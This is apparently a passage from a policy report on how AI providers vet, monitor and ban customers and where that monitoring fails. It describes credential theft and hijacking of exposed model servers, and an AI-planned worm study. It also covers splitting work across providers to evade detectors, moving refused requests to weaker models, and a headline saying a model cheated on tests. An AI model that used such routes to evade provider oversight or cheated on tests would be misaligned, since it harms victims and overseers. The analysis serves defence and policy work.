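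| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Phishing-resistant login, no API keys, company-controlled devices, background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | For individuals, an ID check and a physical security key |
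| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Stronger verification and access controls |

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a test of requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests, or 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Daybreak Red members can use, completed 95.0%. OpenAI wrote and scored the test itself, but a gap that wide suggests that a stolen Red login would be far more useful to an attacker than a stolen Blue one.

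Applicants for the upper tiers have to document their work. A testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with an accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. A small firm with neither needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, report or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but says high demand is delaying Red Team decisions. It reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government.

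OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets the terms of a programme for life scientists. Applicants must belong to an organisation whose mission fits the proposed research, and the organisation must name someone to watch for misuse by its staff. These requirements give OpenAI evidence that a classifier lacks about who is sending requests.

### A thief inherits the owner's approval

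Vetting checks a person or an organisation, but afterwards the provider's servers identify the user only by a credential. If an infostealer copies a vetted researcher's session, the thief gets the researcher's permissions without going through the identity check.

GTG-50020 shows that attackers look for this kind of inheritance. The actor used to break into hotel booking and financial technology platforms, and in one case stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. It then turned to the AI industry, took one vendor's production keys, and attacked about thirty companies in four days. Its stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not released, but it tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed.

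Anthropic does not explain why each route failed, and it has an interest in reporting that its defences held. The failures are what one would expect if the vendor's keys did not give access to the unreleased model. Anthropic says other groups also seek restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. Members of these programmes are therefore better targets than ordinary customers and need better protection.

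OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on 30 April, required individual members who use its most permissive models to log in with passkeys or security keys from 1 June. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system resists phishing. In August, OpenAI tightened the rule, announcing that individuals would need a physical key from 1 September and giving existing members until 1 October. Passkeys stored in software no longer qualify, presumably because a thief might reach them through the cloud account that syncs them.

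Under these settings, OpenAI turns off passwords and recovery by email or text message, and its support staff cannot restore an account. An honest member who loses every key and recovery code may therefore lose the account for good.

How well a hardware key protects against a thief who has copied a session cookie depends on how often the site asks for the key. OpenAI has members register a hardware key specifically for Daybreak, but its overview does not state how often they must use it. Requiring a tap whenever a session moved to a new machine or a new kind of work would stop the thief from continuing there. OpenAI also shortens sessions for these accounts and alerts the owner to new logins.

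A program cannot tap a physical security key, so API access needs a different safeguard. Customers can reach GPT-6 Cyber through the API only from network addresses on an approved list. Anthropic's upper tiers already bar API keys, and Defense Access will too from 15 December 2026. Anthropic instead recommends workload identity federation, in which the platform that runs a program confirms the program's identity.

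Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with each stolen credential. Suppose the firm that summarises its customers' emails gets Defense Access for its security team. Anthropic does not let an API customer attach the programme to the default workspace, so the firm puts it in a separate one. A thief who steals the key used to summarise emails gets a model with the ordinary safeguards. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until an administrator enables it for particular users or projects. Its API used to give a request from an approved project the highest level available unless the developer chose another. Since GPT-6.1 Terra, a request that doesn't specify a level gets standard safeguards. A thief who knows the setting can add it, so the change probably prevents more accidents than deliberate misuse by thieves.

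The risk of credential theft also grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each member's computer has a 1% chance of catching an infostealer in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one infection is 1 − 0.99⁷⁵, or about 53%, among 75 members, 22% among 25, and 5% among five. An organisation that fills all its seats just because they are available takes on much of this risk unnecessarily.

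Customers in OpenAI's biology programme may also have to pay if their credentials are stolen. They must cover OpenAI's liabilities to other people when anyone, including a thief, uses their approved credentials against the programme's terms. They must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorised access, but the addendum sets no deadline for OpenAI to warn them.

### Bans and appeals

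Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year. The company doesn't explain the rise, but much of it probably comes from accounts that fraudsters register in bulk.

The appeal figures for earlier periods come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). Those in the last row come from No AI Lockout, a campaign site that reproduces Anthropic's numbers.

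| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

Anthropic reversed roughly one ban in 800 over the whole period. That is not the rate of wrongful bans, because some people don't appeal and some lose appeals they should have won. If *O* is the number of overturned bans, *a* the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *s* the share of those appeals that succeed, the number of wrongful bans is:

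*W* = *O* / (*a* × *s*)

Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans on appeal in the second half of 2025, but its published figures don't establish how many accounts it wrongly banned. If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and 90% of them won, Anthropic had wrongly banned about 3,800 accounts. If a tenth appealed and half of them won, the number was 34,000, or 2.3% of all bans. The figures also don't include how many accounts Anthropic banned because a thief was using them, so outsiders can't tell how often the victim of a theft also lost the account.

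Anthropic offers an appeal form. The campaign site No AI Lockout complains that ordinary users get "a form and silence", while a public post can sometimes persuade a platform to look again. It concedes that a successful post doesn't show whether the appeal system works. Members of the Cyber Verification Program have a more specific route. Anthropic (2026) told one member by email that its staff review individual blocks if the member submits the details through a form. Rejected applicants to the program can reapply after seven days.

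OpenAI explains less about its identity checks. It tells applicants that nobody can manually override a result and that it has no further details to give about a particular decision. Only some checks allow another try or an appeal. An applicant who fails keeps their existing access.

Practice has been less rigid, at least for some. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *"Organization could not be verified"*, one developer wrote that OpenAI had reset a failed check, and that verifying through a second account had worked. Another wrote that they had a valid ID but could not try again after two attempts. These posts don't show how common such failures are, but they suggest that the outcome sometimes depended on reaching the right employee.

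The owner of a stolen credential needs prompt notice more than an appeal. The best documented example is the email Anthropic sent in August 2026 to users whose sessions had been copied by infostealer malware. Anthropic also contacted victims in the ShinyHunters case, in which the attackers used a stolen key for three weeks. It gives no dates for those contacts, so it is unclear how long the key's owner kept paying.

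### Reports to authorities and rivals

Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its 2026 cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Governments can also request the content of conversations, other records, or emergency disclosure, and Anthropic publishes half-yearly reports on the requests it receives. Those reports presumably leave out the tips that the company volunteers.

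A provider's tip to investigators can put the owner of a stolen credential under suspicion, because the provider's records attribute the thief's activity to the owner. The provider should tell investigators whether it has ruled out theft. Identity checks make a mistaken tip more serious for the owner, because they link the account to a name and a passport photograph.

The agreement by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to share information about distillation puts honest customers at risk. If one company wrongly labels a customer a distiller and the others act on the label, one mistake cuts the customer off from all three companies' models. American antitrust law discourages competitors from jointly refusing to deal with someone, partly for this reason, so the legal doubt about such sharing, which Anthropic wants Congress to remove, also protects customers. Sharing a server address that several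 relays use is safer than sharing a customer's name.

### Policing rivals

Anthropic's report on misuse covers seven areas of harm, including weapons, surveillance, fraud and distillation. Distillation often involves fraud, and a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but distillation also threatens the provider's business, unlike the theft of a voter database. The staff who decide whether an account belongs to a criminal may also decide whether it belongs to a competitor.

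Detection can't fully separate distillation from honest use. Liu and colleagues point out that a single distillation query often looks like an honest one, and an academic who studies how models reason may send many queries that look like distillation. When Anthropic secretly weakened answers to suspected distillers in June 2026, AI researchers were among those who protested.

The security programmes raise a similar conflict. OpenAI's Daybreak, which it calls its "cybersecurity product suite", includes tools that scan code and run security assessments. Members may not build their Daybreak access into products for their own customers, and OpenAI directs firms that want to do so to a partner programme. Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service that a member sells, and does not yet approve products whose users can prompt the model directly. Both companies have a good safety reason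 for these limits, because a vetted firm's customers are not vetted. But OpenAI also gains when a rival maker of security tools has to wait for its permission.

### Users in the wrong country

Some people cannot qualify for access no matter what they prove about themselves. OpenAI accepts identity documents only from countries and territories it supports. It accepts residence permits, so an engineer from an unsupported country who lives in Germany could use a German one. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries but can ban an account for breaking its rules on where it offers service.

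In the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the reasons an organisation may not get access include its legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, since a state could force even an honest laboratory to share its login. But they relate to the applicant's country or clients, which it may be unable to change. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes passwordless login, reports that OpenAI is also tightening restrictions on organisations and jurisdictions it considers high-risk.

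A student in mainland China who wants help with homework therefore has no legitimate way to use Claude. A student who buys access from a relay can hardly appeal when the provider closes the accounts the relay uses. Giving such users legitimate access would take customers away from relays, but the provider would then have to distinguish students from state-backed buyers.

Governments make some of these decisions. Turner reported in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that Anthropic was preparing to restore global access to Claude Fable 5 after the United States lifted export controls. Such controls could cause a customer abroad to lose access even after passing all of the company's checks.

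### What the law requires

No general law in the United States or the European Union appears to require companies that sell access to AI models to identify their customers, as banks must. American sanctions forbid dealing with listed people and organisations, which gives providers a reason to check names, but they don't prescribe a method. The closest American proposal, issued by the Commerce Department in January 2024, would have required cloud companies to verify foreign customers who rent computing. It covered services on which customers run software of their own choosing, so it probably would not have applied to a plain model API. The department had not finalised the rule by mid-2025.

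Rules on reporting incidents exist, but they mostly concern disasters or personal data.

| Rule | What it requires | Status | Would a stolen customer key count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 | Only if it led to a catastrophe |
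| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers report safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Only if grave harm followed |
| EU, AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents without undue delay | Duty since August 2025; the European Commission can enforce it since August 2026 | Only if it led to serious harm, such as a death or disrupted infrastructure |
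| EU, GDPR | Controllers report breaches of personal data to a regulator within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | In force since 2018; the Commission proposed a longer deadline in November 2025 | Possibly, if the thief could read personal data |
| EU, NIS2 Directive | Cloud companies and others give an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident | National laws were due by October 2024, and many countries were late | Rarely, unless the damage was large |

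SB 53 sets its threshold at harm to more than 50 people or a billion dollars of damage from one incident, so a thief who ran up a million-dollar bill would fall far below it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which puts the California and New York rules at some risk.

The GDPR covers session credentials better than API keys, because a thief with someone's login can read their past conversations but a thief with an API key usually can't see what the owner has sent. In their guidance, European regulators treat a mass break-in to bank accounts with stolen passwords as a breach that the bank must report, and the same reasoning could apply to chat accounts.

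European law also gives some grounds for challenging a ban. Under the GDPR, a person can contest a fully automated decision that significantly affects them and demand that a human reconsider it. An Amsterdam appeal court applied this in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed. A freelance programmer who depends on a model could make a similar argument, but a company could not, because the GDPR protects only individuals.

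The EU's Digital Services Act requires a service that stores users' content to give reasons when it closes an account over that content. Larger platforms that spread content to the public must also hear complaints and take part in disputes before an outside body. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers those of its services that fall within the act. Private exchanges with an API aren't published, so the rights to complain and to go to an outside body probably don't reach most API customers. In the United States, a banned customer depends mainly on a contract the provider wrote. OpenAI's biology terms, for example, let it suspend access without a refund "in its sole discretion".

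### Independent review

The provider currently writes the rules, decides whether a customer has broken them, sets the penalty and hears the appeal, and it may profit from the result. An outside reviewer would not gain from banning the provider's competitors. A reviewer could also compare several providers and notice, for instance, that one bans far more people from a particular country without having better evidence against them.

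The main argument against review by an outside panel is speed. A thief can take over a company's cloud or run up a ruinous bill within hours, before any panel could meet. Outsiders would also need to see how the detectors work, and attackers who appealed could use the reasons they received to avoid detection next time.

These objections are strong against review before a provider acts, but much weaker against review afterwards. A provider must be able to revoke a stolen key within minutes, but it can take longer to decide whether to give the owner a new one, whether to ban someone permanently, or whether a security firm in an unfamiliar country qualifies for a programme. Anthropic already takes two weeks or more to decide some programme applications.

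An audit of a random sample of bans would not delay anything. Suppose an auditor examined 1,000 of the 11.4 million bans from the first half of 2026 and judged 20 of them wrong. The error rate for all bans would then probably be between 1.3% and 3.1%, or about 150,000 to 350,000 accounts. At an hour per case, the audit would take one person about six months. It would be much more informative than the appeal figures because it would include people who never complained. But the auditor would have to read some banned users' conversations, including those of people who had done nothing wrong and had never agreed to a second reader.

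## Where does monitoring by providers stop working?

A provider can check only the requests it receives. It receives none when someone runs a model on their own computer, and only part of the job when someone splits it among several providers.

### Models that need no provider

Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters. The user needs no API key, so no company can revoke access, cap spending or review past requests.

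*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights can't monitor users, ban them, run classifiers on their requests or withdraw the model. The developer also can't fix weak safeguards in copies people already have. Before release, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users who have the weights can often reverse this training. However, a bank that runs such a model on its own servers gets more privacy than any zero-retention agreement offers, because no provider receives its text.

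Zhipu released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The security firm Irregular asked it to carry out 13 simulated attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an altered copy with weaker refusals that still handled most normal tasks. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and accuses it of copying Claude, but Irregular also found that the model's refusals were no obstacle.

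Hosting companies can still monitor some use of the largest open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is too big for most users to run themselves, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese account of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Most people therefore use it through a hosting company, which receives every request they send. The company can choose to run classifiers on those requests, but a customer it refuses can look for another host with the same model.

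A thief with a stolen cloud login can avoid model hosts by renting processors on the victim's account and running a model on them. The intruder who requested extra graphics processors through Google's quota service could have done this. The cloud company bills for the processors but doesn't normally inspect what runs on them, so the best signs of the theft are the quota request and the cost.

### Servers left open to the internet

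Suppose the firm that summarises its customers' emails switches to an open-weight model on its own server. It no longer has an API key to steal, but Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, doesn't ask callers for a password by default. If the firm connects the server to the internet without adding one, anyone who finds it can use the model for free. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries.

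Criminals search for these servers systematically. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that decoys run by the authors' employer, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. Cohen and Fogel trace one campaign to a marketplace called silver.inc. Scanners catalogue exposed servers, other machines test whether each one answers and how well, and silver.inc sells the access at 40–60% below the usual price. On average, the tests came two to eight hours after public scanning activity.

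Pillar Security sells protection against such attacks. The sessions it recorded were attempts on decoys, so they don't show how many real servers the campaign exploited. Silver.inc was probably behind only some of those sessions. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from what Cohen and Fogel consider a separate actor, who was looking for servers that connect AI models to companies' files and databases.

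Some of the targets do rely on a provider. Cohen and Fogel list customer-service chatbots that companies put online without a login or usage limit. If such a chatbot runs on Claude, a stranger's request reaches Anthropic from the company's usual server with the company's genuine key, so source-based detection can pick up little except a rise in volume. A use-based safeguard can still refuse a harmful request.

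On 12 June 2026, Sysdig watched someone use an open Ollama server to run an attack tool. The tool scans a target, looks up known weaknesses, writes code to exploit them and tries to break in, with the model deciding each step. It ran for about eight and a half hours and returned two days later for three more sessions. Its requests named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as open-weight ones. Clark, who leads threat research at Sysdig, concludes that the operator was using a stranger's free server instead of a paid API.

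All the targets were on private networks, and the applications named in the tool's requests were made up for practice. Clark thinks the operator was still developing the tool and says its purpose is unclear and might be legitimate, although using the server without permission is illegal. The case is good evidence that someone can develop an attack tool on stolen computing power, but no evidence that the tool has harmed anyone.

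The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could reconstruct how it worked. A provider would have received the same instructions if the operator had used a paid API. But the owner of an exposed server usually isn't reading its logs, and Clark expects them to see only a busier machine and an open port.

Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes two similar incidents. On 19 March 2026, someone connected an exposed Ollama server to HexStrike AI, an open-source collection of more than 150 security tools that an AI model can operate. Another intruder had a real target, but Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt before it finished.

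Owners can prevent all this by requiring a password to use the server. Hosting companies and national security agencies could warn owners without reading any prompts, because search engines for internet-connected machines already list exposed servers. Ollama's developers could also change the default.

### A worm that runs its own model

An intruder who depends on someone else's open server loses access when the owner locks it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Their worm avoids this problem by planning its attacks with an open-weight model that can run on the machines the worm infects. The model dates from 2025 and fits on a single data-centre graphics processor.

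The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it identified weaknesses on 31.3 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 (70% of the network) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The paper gives 73.8% for administrator control, which matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 machines with an identified weakness. The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Using published advisories, it also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts to exploit flaws that became public after the model's training.

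The network was easier to attack than a real one. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, none ran security software, and each could reach all the others. In the main runs, the model used a shared pool of processors instead of the infected machines. In a separate test, the worm installed the model and launched a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

Guan and colleagues conclude that provider controls, even perfect ones, are "structurally irrelevant" to stopping the worm. The conclusion holds however well the worm would do against a defended network, because the worm sends no requests to a provider. The researchers deliberately didn't let it use any API keys it found, but they point out that a future worm could use them. Providers could then detect and cut off that part of its activity.

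Local monitoring is more useful against such a worm than against a stolen key, because the worm has to run on its victims' machines, where it uses graphics processors and opens unusual connections between computers. Guan and colleagues left out any means of hiding these signs and expect that real attackers could add some. They recommend patching faster and dividing networks so that an infected machine can reach few others.

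### Records divided among companies

Even when every request reaches some provider, each provider may see too little to recognise the harm. Consider the five-part phishing kit from the example of Isak and Dressman's detector. Suppose a user gets two parts from one company, two from another and the last from a third. If each company's detector raises an alarm at three parts, none will raise one.

The dating-app studio that used Claude to impersonate people divided its work in a similar way. Anthropic says the studio deliberately gave several AI companies separate roles. Besides Claude, it used a small model to suggest replies to the real people it had hired, and an image-editing model to make profile pictures. Anyone who saw only the picture requests would have had little reason to suspect fraud. Anthropic passed its findings to the other companies.

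Offering a model through several cloud platforms can split the record of its use. Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic, AWS or Google, and AWS kept the text of Fable 5 requests without passing it to Anthropic. Someone with an account at each company would leave three separate records.

A model router gives customers one address for many companies' models, so it can see a customer's combined work where each provider sees only a part. On OpenRouter, one such service, Chinese models' share of companies' text tokens rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to a report that RedMonk cites. A router could look for misuse across providers, but its customers would have to trust one more company with their text. Anthropic found that MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect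 the exchanges for training.

Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, so Anthropic received the requests but had no accounts for the customers who wrote them. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of camera surveillance data on one person, believing that Moonshot's model was doing the work. Anthropic could ban the accounts that Moonshot used, but it could not ban the customer, whose account was with Moonshot.

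Companies share findings once one of them has recognised an operation, but in the phishing example none of the three has noticed anything to share. To catch that user, they would have to compare ordinary customers' records before suspecting anyone, which would invade privacy far more than sharing a relay's address.

### Moving to a less guarded model

When a provider refuses a request, the user may take it to another provider. Zhipu's staff did so after Claude Fable's safeguards spoiled their attempt to copy its hacking skills. They built practice challenges from public data on software flaws and collected solutions from another American company's top model, using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers.

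Zhipu ran this campaign shortly before it released GLM-5.3. It is unknown how much of the model's skill came from the campaign and how much from Zhipu's own research. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the general public. An attacker who can choose among models good enough for the job can use the one with the weakest safeguards.

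The relay that sent virologists' refused requests to a competitor's model had automated this kind of switch. Honest users also switch models after a refusal. According to @IT, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, asked closed models for help while it was under attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it defended itself with one of Zhipu's GLM models. Membership of a trusted access programme might have prevented the refusals.

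An attacker who moves to another model can still lose a great deal of ability. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 against leading American models with their safeguards switched off. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the American models developed attacks that could run arbitrary code in 20 of 41 ExploitBench tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the leading models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten tries.

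An attacker who switched to Kimi K3 that month because of the American safeguards would therefore have been much worse at writing such attacks. A month later, GLM-5.3 offered almost the same success rate as Mythos Preview, although closed models had improved since then as well. (Anthropic's success rates aren't comparable with the two institutes', because the tests had different set-ups.)

A provider also can't monitor anyone who moves to an open-weight model. Anthropic could warn victims in the ShinyHunters case because the attackers had used Claude. If they had run GLM-5.3 on their own processors, no AI company would have had a record of their targets. A provider therefore has some reason to watch a suspicious account for a while before blocking it, but the attacker may find another victim in the meantime.

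### How long closed models stay ahead

The benefit of a refusal depends on how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each leading open-weight model, it gives the date when a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

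The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters on 4 November. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If so, their lead is longer, but a key stolen from an ordinary customer doesn't give access to those unreleased models.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged closed models in general ability by an average of four months in 2026 up to May. The lag differs by skill. For hacking, Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

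| Source | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

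The current lag in hacking ability may be shorter than measured, because the measurements predate Kimi K3.1 Pro. The measured lag also depends on the test. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, which was only about four months older.

AISI regards the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A few months may not be enough, because many organisations are slow to patch their systems. Guan and colleagues note that the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, although a patch for the flaw it used had been available for months.

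For crimes that need less skill, the preparation time is already over. The worm in their study relied on a model from 2025 and on known weaknesses, and open-weight models can write convincing scam letters. Open-weight models are also cheaper for such work. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 at list price, $46 with GLM-5.2 or $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can manage with the cheapest of these has little reason to steal a key. Attackers who need more capable models than the open-weight ones still depend on closed models, whose providers receive every request.

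People whose API keys have been stolen still need the provider's monitoring even as open-weight models improve, because relay customers pay for Claude when they could use free models.
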